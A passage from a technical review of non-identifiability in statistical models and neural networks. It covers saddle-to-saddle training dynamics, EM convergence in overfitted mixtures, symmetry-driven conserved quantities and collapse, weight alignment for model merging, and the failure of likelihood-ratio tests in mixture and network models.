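*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theorem on copied units to convolutional and attention layers. It also shows that certain relations between units persist throughout training. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal and the network continues to behave like a smaller one. In this account, training leaves a saddle where the network acts as if it had h units, moves close to a set where it acts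 as if it had h + 1, and slows down at the next saddle. The loss curve alternates between plateaus and sudden drops, and the solutions become more complex at each stage.

The saddles that the networks visited contained units with weights near zero, units with proportional weights, or, in networks without activation functions, units whose weights were linear combinations of other units' weights. These patterns differ from the duplicate units in the Milnor attractor of the two-unit network, but they also make some units redundant.

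In networks without activation functions, the data determine the stages. Small weights grow exponentially along each direction of correlation between inputs and outputs, at a rate equal to the correlation's strength. Suppose two such directions have strengths 2 and 1, and all weights start at about 0.0001. When the first direction has grown to about 1, the second is still only about 0.01, so the network behaves as though it had a single unit. In networks with quadratic units, the initial weights determine the stages, because some units start with an advantage and outgrow the rest. Zhang and colleagues support the step from saddle to saddle with heuristic arguments, and their detailed analysis covers only two-layer networks of these two types.

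The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove this for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at scale 1. A rough argument gives the right law. If the small layers all have size a, the gradient for each is proportional to the product of the other r − 1, so

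ȧ = Γa^(r−1),

where Γ measures the linear correlation between the input and the target. For r = 2, a grows exponentially, and the escape takes a time proportional to log(1/ε)/Γ. For r = 3 or more, the time is proportional to ε^(−(r−2))/Γ. The table ignores constants and sets Γ = 1.

| Layers that start small | Time for ε = 0.01 | Time for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
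| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With four small layers, the rough equation is ȧ = a³, the cubic law of the overfitted network with its direction reversed. The network's total depth changes only the constants. The theory does not apply when Γ = 0, which happens when the target has no linear correlation with the inputs. Rawal and DeWeese also find that, for a network with one output, a target made of several features produces a single first escape rather than one per feature.

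*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, along the best direction for leaving the origin, the deeper weight matrices of a ReLU network are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. So a deep ReLU network also begins with a simple function, although the theory of Amari and colleagues does not cover this case. What happens after the first escape is less certain. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that training moves from saddle to saddle until the end is an open problem, particularly for deeper networks.

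### EM on overfitted mixtures

Statisticians usually fit mixtures with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps. The E-step uses the current parameters to compute the probability that each observation came from each component. The M-step re-estimates the parameters, weighting the observations by these probabilities. EM has no learning rate, but it slows near the critical set in much the same way as gradient descent.

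Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, studied a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at θ and −θ, with fixed weights. The data come from a single standard normal distribution, so the true θ is zero and the model is overfitted. If the weights are equal, the two steps of EM combine into one formula:

θ_new = (1/n) Σ xᵢ tanh(θxᵢ).

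For small θ, tanh(θx) is approximately θx − θ³x³/3. The averages of x² and x⁴ for a standard normal variable are 1 and 3, so with unlimited data

θ_new ≈ θ − θ³.

This is the cubic law again, and going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 4,950 iterations.

With n observations, the average of x² is 1 + δ instead of 1. If δ is positive, the update becomes θ_new ≈ (1 + δ)θ − θ³, and EM converges to θ = √δ, which is the usual n^(−1/4) error of such overfitted mixtures. Shrinking θ to that size takes about 1/θ², or √n, iterations. Dwivedi and colleagues prove both rates, up to logarithms and an arbitrarily small change in the exponents. Ignoring constants, EM needs about 1,000 iterations to reach an error of about 0.03 with a million observations, while in a regular model it would need about log n, or 14, iterations to reach an error of about 0.001.

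Holding the weights fixed at unequal values removes the problem. With weights of 0.3 on θ and 0.7 on −θ, the mixture has mean −0.4θ, so θ affects the distribution at first order and the Fisher information at zero is positive. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, each iteration then reduces θ by at least 8%. With n samples, EM takes about log n iterations and its error is of order n^(−1/2). In their simulations the error fell as n^(−0.48). As the weights approach equality, their bound on the number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/ρ², where ρ is the difference between the weights.

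But analysts rarely know the weights beforehand. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the fast case as special because their simulations also showed slow convergence in several other overfitted mixtures, including some with more than two components. When EM also had to estimate the weights, it converged quickly if the starting weights were unequal enough.

A different algorithm can shorten the computation. *Instability, Computational Efficiency and Statistical Accuracy* (2020) analyses Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the second derivative, on the same problem. For the loss u⁴/4, each Newton step multiplies u by 2/3, so a tenfold reduction takes six steps. Neither Newton's method nor the natural gradient makes the estimate more accurate, because the maximum likelihood estimate has the n^(−1/4) error even when computed exactly.

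### Enforcing identifiability during training

Another approach is to change the parameters so that training never reaches the critical set. Esser and Nielsen (2022), in *On the Influence of Enforcing Model Identifiability on Learning dynamics*, do this for Gaussian mixtures by putting the means in order. For two components, they train μ₁ and a gap Δ, and set

μ₂ = μ₁ + Δ, with Δ > 0.

The condition on Δ fixes the order of the means and excludes the point where they coincide. A minimum gap can hold training a fixed distance from that point. In the paper's version of EM, the M-step updates μ₁ with Δ held fixed and then updates Δ.

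The method was tested on 200 points from an equal mixture with means −5.1 and −5, starting from estimates of −2.5 and 2. The likelihood converged quickly in both the old and new coordinates. In the new coordinates, the estimated means approached the true ones faster and did not curve towards the line μ₁ = μ₂ as they did in the old coordinates. Plots of the average gradient near the critical set also showed larger gradients and shallower valleys in the new coordinates.

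The evidence is limited to a few such examples, and Esser and Nielsen say that comparing the two speeds analytically is difficult. Ordering the means also may not remove the slowdown, because replacing (μ₁, μ₂) with (μ₁, Δ) is a linear change of coordinates, which cannot alter the rank of the Fisher information matrix. That rank still drops at Δ = 0. If the data come from a single normal distribution, gradient descent in the new coordinates should therefore still shrink the gap at a rate proportional to its cube. Imposing a minimum gap prevents this, but it also excludes the single normal distribution, which is the correct model in that case.

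The data also make the test hard to interpret. With 200 observations, the standard error of the estimated squared gap is about 0.4, but the true squared gap is only 0.01, so no algorithm can reliably distinguish this mixture from a single normal distribution. The experiment can therefore show that the parameters moved faster, but not that the method estimates such a small gap accurately. For neural networks, Esser and Nielsen only sketch the corresponding change, in which each weight equals the previous one plus a positive gap, and leave its effect on training to future work.

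## Does non-identifiability harm or help large networks?

The case against non-identifiability is that redundant parameters take up memory, cause plateaus in training, and make individual weights hard to interpret. The case for it is that redundancy helps large networks train well and generalise to new data.

The simplest arguments that non-identifiability harms or helps large networks are weak. Exact redundancy wastes only about 4% of the weights in the attention heads counted earlier. Relabelling the units copies bad settings as well as good ones, so the number of copies does not by itself make a good setting easier to find. This weakens an argument from the 1990s, reported in *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, that different training runs of a large network may end with similar behaviour because its best setting has an immense number of copies.

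The objection to interpreting single units applies to a transformer whose layers can be rotated together, but not to a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units, where only the order and signs of the units can change without affecting the output.

### What the best-fitting network always learns

Chatterjee and Sudijono proved two theorems that link non-identifiability to what a model can learn. Both concern regression with mean squared error, where a model predicts Y from X. A model that ignores X does best by always predicting the mean of Y, which gives an error equal to the variance of Y.

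The first theorem is that the best-fitting feedforward network beats this constant prediction if the mean of Y depends on X at all. The network needs at least one hidden layer and a linear output, and Y must have finite variance. X must have a density if the units are tanh-like, but can have any distribution if they are ReLUs and the last hidden layer has at least two of them. The proof shows that some flat boundary divides the inputs into two regions with different average values of Y. Steep hidden units can approximate a jump at that boundary, and the output layer can set the prediction on each side.

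The second theorem concerns smooth models with d parameters that can produce a constant function at some value θ₀. It assumes that:

- the Fisher information matrix at θ₀ is invertible;
- any function close to this constant has parameters close to θ₀, a condition called strong identifiability;
- the second derivatives with respect to the parameters have finite mean squares near θ₀;
- X can take more than d + 1 values.

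Under these conditions there is a non-constant function g such that, if Y = g(X), the best fit is the constant. To first order, the model can change its predictions near θ₀ in only d independent ways, and we can choose a small g that is uncorrelated with all of them. Small changes in the parameters then don't bring the model closer to g, and strong identifiability ensures that distant parameters don't either.

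Chatterjee and Sudijono compare logistic regression, σ(α + βx), with the one-unit network γ + δσ(α + βx), where σ is the logistic function. For example, let X be standard normal, and let Y equal 1 with probability 0.6 when |X| is above 0.674 and with probability 0.4 otherwise. The two cases are equally common. The best logistic regression predicts 0.5 everywhere, because a rising curve's losses on one side of zero cancel its gains on the other. The network can jump steeply at 0.674, predicting 0.6 above that point and 0.467 below it. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.2467, compared with 0.24 for the best possible predictor.

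The theorems imply that a smooth model of this kind can always learn something only if it violates one of the identifiability conditions. Violating one is not enough, though. The product model y = abx is non-identifiable, but if Y = X² − 1 and X is standard normal, its best fit is ab = 0, so it learns nothing. Exchangeable units are not enough either, because the swapped copies of θ₀ allow the same d changes, and none of these helps fit g. The logistic network always learns something because of its critical set. When δ = 0, the output is constant and α and β are free, so the network can add a small amount of whichever curve correlates with Y.

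Both theorems describe the best fit when the distribution is fully known. With finite data, the advantage may be undetectable. In the example, an analyst who already knew where to put the jump would still need about 600 observations to detect it reliably, and the network can also fit jumps that exist only in the noise. The theorems also leave out optimisation. Chatterjee and Sudijono point out that gradient descent may fail to learn a function that a network can easily express.

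### Conserved quantities

Symmetry also affects which of the equivalent solutions training reaches. In the product model the loss L depends only on ab. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

ȧ = −L′(ab)·b, ḃ = −L′(ab)·a,

and therefore

d/dt (a² − b²) = 2aȧ − 2bḃ = −2L′ab + 2L′ab = 0.

The data determine only the product ab. Training leaves a² − b² unchanged, so the starting point determines which weights with that product it reaches. If the true product is 2, training from (1, 1) ends at (1.41, 1.41), and training from (3, 0) ends at (3.07, 0.65).

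The loss is constant along the path (eᵗa, e⁻ᵗb), so its gradient, and therefore the motion, is perpendicular to (a, −b). The same argument works for other rescaling symmetries. For a ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of the incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights. For an attention head without biases or rotary encoding, it is the whole matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K, which contains 2,080 separate numbers when the head has size 64. Pure rotations produce no conserved quantity of this kind.

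The conserved value also affects the speed of training. Write p for the product ab and C for a² − b². With inputs of mean square 1 and a true product of 2,

ṗ = −√(C² + 4p²)·(p − 2).

If both weights start near zero, C and p are tiny, so the factor multiplying the gradient is also tiny and training begins with a plateau. If C = 9, that factor never falls below 9, while in the identifiable model y = sx it is always 1. The redundant model can therefore learn more slowly or more quickly than the identifiable one. In practice, part of the speedup is lost because the largest stable step size shrinks as the factor grows.

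With steps of finite size η, a² − b² is only approximately conserved. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of that step's loss with respect to the product. In full-batch training, g tends to zero and the difference gradually stops changing. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so g keeps fluctuating even at the solution. With standard normal inputs and noise, batches of one example and η = 0.01, the difference shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 10,000 steps. The noise slowly moves the weights towards the solutions with a² = b², where the loss is flattest.

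### How noise draws networks towards simpler ones

The noise can also remove units. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, whatever the batch size or learning rate. One such set, familiar from saddle-to-saddle training, contains the networks in which two units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Another contains the networks in which all of a unit's weights are zero, provided its activation function is zero at zero.

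Noise can attract the parameters to such a set because it weakens as they approach. Suppose that every step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the weight, so in the long run it shrinks to zero. In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that the set {0} attracts the parameter if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

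and does not if the sum is negative. D measures the strength of the gradient noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Enough noise can therefore hold a parameter at a local maximum of the loss. Their example is the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², with minima at ±√μ and a maximum at 0. When they add noise of size ζθ, the parameter collapses to the maximum once ζ exceeds √(2μ).

For a single tanh unit, y = w₂ tanh(w₁x), trained with learning rate η and artificial label noise of size ζ, the corresponding condition is

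ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ².

The right-hand side is the size of the least-squares slope. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 2, weights that start close enough to zero will probably stay there if that size is below 0.2. Chatterjee and Sudijono's first theorem guarantees that the best-fitting network uses even a weak relationship, but noisy training can end at a network that does not use it.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers they found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. Batch size had a more complicated effect, although the simple theory depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

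They also tested whether collapse could explain why training for a long time at a high learning rate improves generalisation. They trained networks at a rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time, then lowered it to 0.01. Although training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, networks that stayed at the high rate for longer had fewer independent units and higher final test accuracy. This fits their analysis of linear networks, in which noise prevents the network from learning the weakest correlations in the data. Missing these correlations helps if they are accidental but does harm if they are real. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, since training for longer at a high rate changes other things too.

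*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) treats the same phenomenon as a loss of capacity. It reports that the gradients span fewer directions as more units become trapped. Its remedy, called syre, adds fixed random numbers to the weights to break the symmetries.

### Removing or aligning symmetries

Merging experiments test how much of the separation between trained networks is due to symmetry. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a network that performs badly. The loss barrier at this midpoint is the averaged network's loss minus the average loss of the original two.

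In 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced Git Re-Basin, a set of methods that reorder the hidden units of one network to match those of another. One of these methods, weight matching, needs no data. It goes through the layers repeatedly, choosing for each layer the order of units that makes the two networks' weights most similar.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, instead built networks with fewer symmetries. In one design, they chose a different random subset of incoming weights for each unit and fixed those weights at constants much larger than typical trained weights. In another, they replaced the activation function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. Both networks in a pair shared the same fixed values. The table gives midpoint barriers averaged over at least five pairs.

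| Network and task | Standard | Git Re-Basin | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feedforward network, digits | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, eight times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from each network's initial weights to its trained weights. It fell steadily for 26% of 300 standard ResNets and for all 300 with fixed weights. However, the asymmetric networks sometimes took longer to train, which would be surprising if symmetry were mainly an obstacle.

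These designs change more than symmetry. Lim and colleagues trained networks to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights. One predictor, DeepSets, is unaffected by the order of the units, so removing that symmetry should not help it. Yet the share of variance it explained rose from 0.855 for standard ResNets to 0.936 for those with fixed weights. Chernov and Novitskij (2025), in *The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles of asymmetric networks improved more as members were added than ensembles of ordinary networks did. An ensemble averages its members' outputs, which don't depend on how each member orders its units, so removing that symmetry does not explain this benefit either.

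In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) found that setting the fixed weights to zero still removed the permutation symmetry in theory, but the barrier stayed high. Their explanation is that real inputs are strongly correlated, so a unit with no connection to one pixel can reconstruct it from others, and nearly any unit can still learn any feature. With large fixed weights, some features require small trained weights in one unit and large ones in another, so each feature tends to end up in the same unit in every run.

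This effect depends on how many dimensions the data vary in. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights on data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. Averaging two networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points with 2 dimensions, 15.7 with 8 and 6.1 with 32, although the researchers tested only two pairs in each case. When the data vary in few dimensions, many units have nearly the same fixed weights, so those units remain interchangeable.

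Large fixed weights also have a drawback. If the trained part of each unit is small compared with the fixed part, the network stays close to its random starting features, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate certain functions well. The layer's output is also nearly linear in the trained weights, so averaging the weights almost averages the outputs. Some of the low barriers in the table may come from this restriction rather than from the loss of symmetry.

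### Transformers and very wide networks

Aligning two transformers takes more than reordering their units. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also rotated the vector space that a transformer's layers share. They trained small vision transformers and a six-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch and measured the highest loss barrier along the line between two networks.

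| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned methods train the alignment to lower the merged network's loss, so they directly optimise what the table measures. This does not undermine the result, because the transformations leave the original networks' outputs unchanged, and Theus and colleagues measured the barriers on test data. However, this training requires data and computation. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to mixture-of-experts models. People who merge fine-tuned copies of one language model can usually skip alignment because, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a shared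 starting point already keeps the units in the same order.

Two solutions can be connected even if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them, because a curve of equivalent parameter settings may join them, as the hyperbola does in the product model. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) explains such curved low-loss paths using continuous symmetries and derives cases where the loss does not stay low along the straight path.

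A low barrier also does not mean that two networks are the same up to relabelling. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes very wide networks that merge without any reordering. Each network's weights barely respond to the other's internal signals, so the merged network carries out both computations side by side. Averaging the weights halves the signals at every layer, so in a four-layer network without biases the final scores are one-eighth of the average of the original scores. Rescaling them restores a low loss.

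Earlier experiments needed as many as 8,192 units per hidden layer for this. Ito and colleagues search for an order of units that minimises interference, which is the opposite of matching similar units, and find that narrower networks are then enough. They merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, a case where weight matching works poorly. Redundancy is useful here because the directions that one network does not use have room for the other.

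### Finding redundant directions

To use redundant directions deliberately, one has to find them. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, defines a dead direction as a unit vector u along which the Fisher information fades to zero as the parameters approach a set that reproduces the true distribution. If t measures the distance to this set and the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks as t²ᵏ, then

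uᵀGu is proportional to t^(2(k−1)).

An ordinary direction has k = 1, and its information does not fall to zero. The normal distribution with mean θ³ has divergence θ⁶/2, so k = 3. Its information is 9θ⁴, which falls to zero as the fourth power of θ, as predicted. Measuring how fast the information falls therefore gives k, which determines that direction's contribution to the learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity used in Bayesian model selection.

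The method needs only quantities from ordinary training passes, whereas existing estimates of the learning coefficient rely on random sampling around the trained network. Shirodkar recovered the predicted values numerically in three controlled families of models. The predictions for training paths do not cover Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, because Adam rescales each weight separately and so does not preserve the symmetries. Shirodkar constructed a variant that preserves them. The method also has to distinguish information that is fading to zero from information that is merely small, the same difficulty that makes numerical rank tests unreliable.

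### Recovering quantities of interest

Many users don't need to recover the weights. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, study when a quantity Q can be recovered from observations Φ even though the parameters cannot. If the rank of Φ's derivative is constant nearby, Q is locally a smooth function of Φ exactly when, to first order, every small parameter change that leaves Φ unchanged also leaves Q unchanged. The bird-ringing analysis used the same kind of test to find its estimable combinations of parameters. Descours and Lacour extend the test to the distribution of a wide network's parameters, which is infinite-dimensional.

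Their main example is a network that has learned the temperature u(t, x) of a material over time. The heat equation says that the rate of change of u equals the diffusivity times Δu, the sum of its second derivatives in space. The least-squares estimate of the diffusivity is

Q = ∫ (∂u/∂t)·Δu / ∫ (Δu)²,

with both integrals taken over time and space. Software can compute the derivatives from the network, and equivalent weights give the same answer because they give the same temperatures. For networks with one wide hidden layer of N units, Descours and Lacour also prove that random variation in Q between training runs is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√N.

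They do not address numerical stability, which matters here because a network can fit temperatures closely and still have inaccurate second derivatives. The ratio also becomes unreliable where the temperature profile is nearly straight.

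## Why do likelihood-ratio tests fail in these models?

Every estimate depends on an earlier choice of model size. A biologist may want to know whether a population contains one group or two, and an engineer may want to know whether a network needs another hidden unit. The larger model always fits at least as well, because it contains the smaller one as a special case. The likelihood-ratio test is the usual way to decide whether the improvement is more than chance. Its statistic is

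λ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀),

where L₁ and L₀ are the maximum likelihoods of the larger and the smaller model. The null hypothesis is that the smaller model is true. In 1938 Samuel Wilks proved that, in regular models, λ then approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, an analyst rejects the smaller model if λ exceeds 3.84 for one extra parameter, or 5.99 for two.

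### Where Wilks's argument breaks

Suppose the null hypothesis fixes all k parameters of a regular model at θ₀. Moving a small step δ away from θ₀ changes the log-likelihood by about

Sᵀδ − ½nδᵀGδ,

where n is the number of observations, S is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the whole sample and G is the Fisher information matrix. The largest value of this expression is SᵀG⁻¹S/(2n), so λ is about SᵀG⁻¹S/n. Since S has covariance nG, this is a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, which is Wilks's chi-squared distribution. The argument needs a single point to expand around and a matrix G that has an inverse.

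A mixture has neither. Let

p(x) = (1 − v)ψ(x) + vψ(x − t),

where ψ is again the standard normal density and a second group, with share v, is centred at t. If the data come from a single standard normal distribution, the true parameters form two crossing lines, v = 0 and t = 0, and G is singular on both.

At v = 0 the location t has no meaning. Statisticians call this Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who in 1977 and 1987 studied tests with a parameter that exists only under the alternative hypothesis. The same problem arises in a regression whose slope may change at an unknown point τ, because if the slope never changes, there is no τ to estimate.

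If t were known in advance, λ would be zero in half of all samples, because v cannot be negative, and would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in the other half. A cutoff of 3.84 would then give 2.5% false positives. An analyst who doesn't know t is in effect running this test at every possible t and keeping the largest result, which raises the false positive rate. With ten independent tests, for example, the chance that at least one exceeds 3.84 is 22%.

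Mixtures complicate Davies's problem because the null hypothesis also holds at t = 0. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat pointed out in *Testing in locally conic models, and application to mixture models* (1997) that the usual expansion is not uniformly accurate near t = 0. The terms it leaves out can grow without bound as the two components approach each other.

### Distance and direction

The locally conic parameterisation deals with non-identifiability by changing coordinates. One coordinate, ξ, measures the distance from the true distribution, and the other, ω, gives the direction in which the model leaves it. At ξ = 0 every ω gives the same distribution, so all the non-identifiability is in ω, and ξ can be estimated consistently from the data. ξ is scaled so that the Fisher information along every direction is 1. The cone model has this form, with its apex at ξ = 0 and its angle as ω.

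In the mixture, t supplies the direction. The derivative of the log-density with respect to v, taken at v = 0, is e^(tx − t²/2) − 1, and its variance is e^(t²) − 1. The scaled distance is therefore ξ = v√(e^(t²) − 1), and the derivative with respect to ξ is

s_t(x) = (e^(tx − t²/2) − 1) / √(e^(t²) − 1).

As t shrinks to zero from above, s_t(x) approaches x, so the direction remains well defined where the two components meet.

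Now fix a direction ω and let Y(ω) be the sum of s_ω(xᵢ) over the sample, divided by √n. Under the null hypothesis Y(ω) is approximately standard normal. Moving a distance ξ in this direction raises the log-likelihood by about

√n ξY(ω) − ½nξ².

If Y(ω) is positive, the best distance is Y(ω)/√n and the gain is ½Y(ω)². Otherwise the best distance is zero and there is no gain. Doubling the gain and choosing the best direction gives

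λ ≈ sup_ω [max(Y(ω), 0)]².

The variables Y(ω) form a Gaussian random field, meaning that they are jointly normal, with one variable for each direction. In the mixture, the correlation is 0.67 between the variables at t = 1 and t = 2, and 0.01 between those at t = 3 and t = 6. *Testing the order of a model using locally conic parametrization* (Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat, 1999) extends the result to tests of any number of components against a larger number. The supremum is then taken over the part of each direction that the smaller model cannot fit.

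The 2006 review by Amari and colleagues prints this limit as 2 sup Y(ω)², but the factor of 2 is a mistake. The review's own derivation gives a log-likelihood gain of ½Y(ω)², and the likelihood-ratio statistic is twice that gain, so the limit should be sup Y(ω)². In a regular model, Y(ω) is the component of a k-dimensional standard normal vector along ω, so sup Y(ω)² is the vector's squared length. Its mean is k, as Wilks's theorem requires, whereas the printed formula would give a mean of 2k.

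### How fast the statistic grows

If the model has arbitrarily many nearly independent directions, the supremum has no finite limit. The largest of m independent squared standard normal variables is about 2 log m when m is large, so λ grows with the number of such directions.

John Hartigan showed in 1985 that λ tends to infinity in the mixture above when t is unbounded. He conjectured a rate of log log n, which Liu and Shao confirmed in 2004. A rough explanation of the rate counts the nearly independent directions, which are a few units of t apart. The largest of n standard normal observations is near √(2 log n), so components much further out have no data to fit. The number of useful directions is therefore proportional to √(log n). The largest of m independent squared standard normals is about 2 log m, so λ grows like 2 log √(log n) = log log n. Between a hundred and a million observations,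 log log n rises only from 1.5 to 2.6.

The failure can be worse in neural networks. *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) considers tanh networks with one input and unbounded weights. If such a network has even one more hidden unit than the true function needs, λ grows past any fixed bound as the sample grows. The extra unit can form a steep step near the edge of the input distribution, where it affects very few observations, and there is always room for a step that affects even fewer.

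With at least two surplus units, λ grows at least in proportion to log n. Two steep units of opposite sign can form a bump over any chosen interval of inputs, and bumps over separate intervals give uncorrelated directions. Fukumizu proved that the number of usable intervals, m, can grow as a small power of n, which makes 2 log m proportional to log n. Log n rises from 4.6 at a hundred observations to 13.8 at a million. The second surplus unit matters because λ grows only as log log n when a single step-function unit is fitted to pure noise. The 2006 review reports the log n rate for multilayer networks "under a certain condition" without stating the condition. Olteanu and Rynkiewicz found that λ also diverges in some cases for mixtures of experts.

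When the statistic diverges, a correct cutoff must rise with n, which reduces the test's power. In *Asymptotic distribution and local power of the log-likelihood ratio test for mixtures*, Azaïs, Gassiat and Mercadier studied the two-component mixture with unbounded t when the second group's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the limit, a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects such a group only 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A simple test based on the sample mean does better. Their practical advice is limited to very large datasets that may contain a tiny group far from the rest, for which they prefer a test based on moments or overall fit.

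### Why bounding the parameters helps

If the analyst restricts t to a range such as −5 to 5, the model has only a few nearly independent directions. The supremum of the field is then finite, and λ has a limiting distribution. That distribution is still not chi-squared, and no single table can give the test's cutoff, because it depends on the chosen bounds and on where the true distribution lies within them. Azaïs and colleagues report that the likelihood-ratio test usually has more power than tests based on moments when the bounds are not too wide.

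*Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) derives the same kind of limit for neural networks whose parameters lie in a suitable bounded set. But bounding the parameters does not always prevent λ from diverging. Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat cite a mixture of shifted exponential distributions in which λ diverges with probability one half despite bounded shifts, and λ can also diverge in hidden Markov models with bounded parameters.

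*On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (Zhang and Volgushev, 2025) considers testing a known mixture of normal or Poisson distributions against every other mixture with component parameters in the same bounded range. It proves that, when the known mixture is the true distribution, λ converges if that mixture has finitely many components and diverges otherwise. A mixture whose means are spread evenly over an interval, for example, can shift weight between parts of the interval in any number of independent ways, each of which adds another squared normal variable to λ. A mixture with finitely many components has far less freedom to shift weight.

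### What a chi-squared cutoff does in practice

Many analysts have nevertheless used Wilks's cutoff, with the number of extra parameters as the degrees of freedom. Simulations show that this can make the false-positive rate too high or too low. The table gives the rates for tests of one component against two, at a cutoff meant to give 5%.

| Components | Cutoff | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
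| Normal, known variance, n = 1,000 | 5.99 | below 1% |
| Exponential, n = 1,000 | 5.99 | below 1% |
| Poisson, n = 1,000 | 5.99 | 1% to 2.5% |
| Normal, common unknown variance, n below 1,000 | 5.99 | about 5% |
| Normal, separate variances of at least 10⁻⁶ | 7.81 | 10% to 17% |
| Normal, separate variances of at least 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.81 | 17% to 25% |

The first three rows follow from percentiles that Böhning, Dietz and colleagues (1994) simulated in *The distribution of the likelihood ratio for mixtures of densities*. The others follow from earlier simulations that Shi and Drton (2024) review in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*. For the last two rows, the simulated distribution of λ fell between two chi-squared distributions, both with more than the three degrees of freedom expected from the three extra parameters. The rates in those rows come from these two chi-squared distributions.

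The models in these two rows need a minimum variance because the likelihood otherwise has no maximum. If a component is centred on a single observation, its density there grows without limit as its variance shrinks towards zero. Lowering the minimum lets the model get closer to this meaningless fit, which changes the error rate, even though an analyst might consider the minimum a technical detail.

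The figure for normal components with known variance is probably too low. Böhning and colleagues found that the 95th percentile of λ was 2.37 with 1,000 observations and 2.23 with 10,000. But the two-component model includes mixtures with equal weights, and for those alone the limiting 95th percentile is 2.71. A larger model cannot have a smaller λ, so their algorithm, an accelerated version of EM, must often have stopped short of the maximum. EM is slow near the critical set. They thought that missed maxima had a negligible effect, but these percentiles suggest that the effect was not negligible.

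### The parametric bootstrap

The most direct remedy is to simulate the distribution of λ for the problem at hand. The analyst fits the smaller model, generates 99 artificial datasets from it, computes λ for each, and rejects the smaller model if the real λ is among the five largest of all 100 values. Shi and Drton note that resampling the original data is not a safe substitute. Using the same fitting algorithm on every dataset also reduces the harm from missed maxima, since they affect the real and artificial datasets alike.

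The method's main drawback is computation, because both models must be fitted 99 more times, each time from several starting points. It keeps most of the likelihood-ratio test's power but cannot restore the power that the test loses when the parameters are unbounded. The false-positive rate is also only approximately 5%, because the artificial data come from a fitted model rather than the true one.

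The bootstrap can help even when Wilks's theorem applies. *A likelihood ratio test of a homoscedastic normal mixture* compares mixtures with equal and unequal variances. Both have the same number of components, so the null hypothesis is regular as long as the components are distinct. In simulations, the chi-squared cutoff was reasonable only with at least 2,000 observations and well-separated components, whereas the parametric bootstrap worked well for small and medium samples.

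### Penalised and EM tests

Another approach is to change the statistic until it has a simple limit. The modified likelihood-ratio test adds a penalty such as

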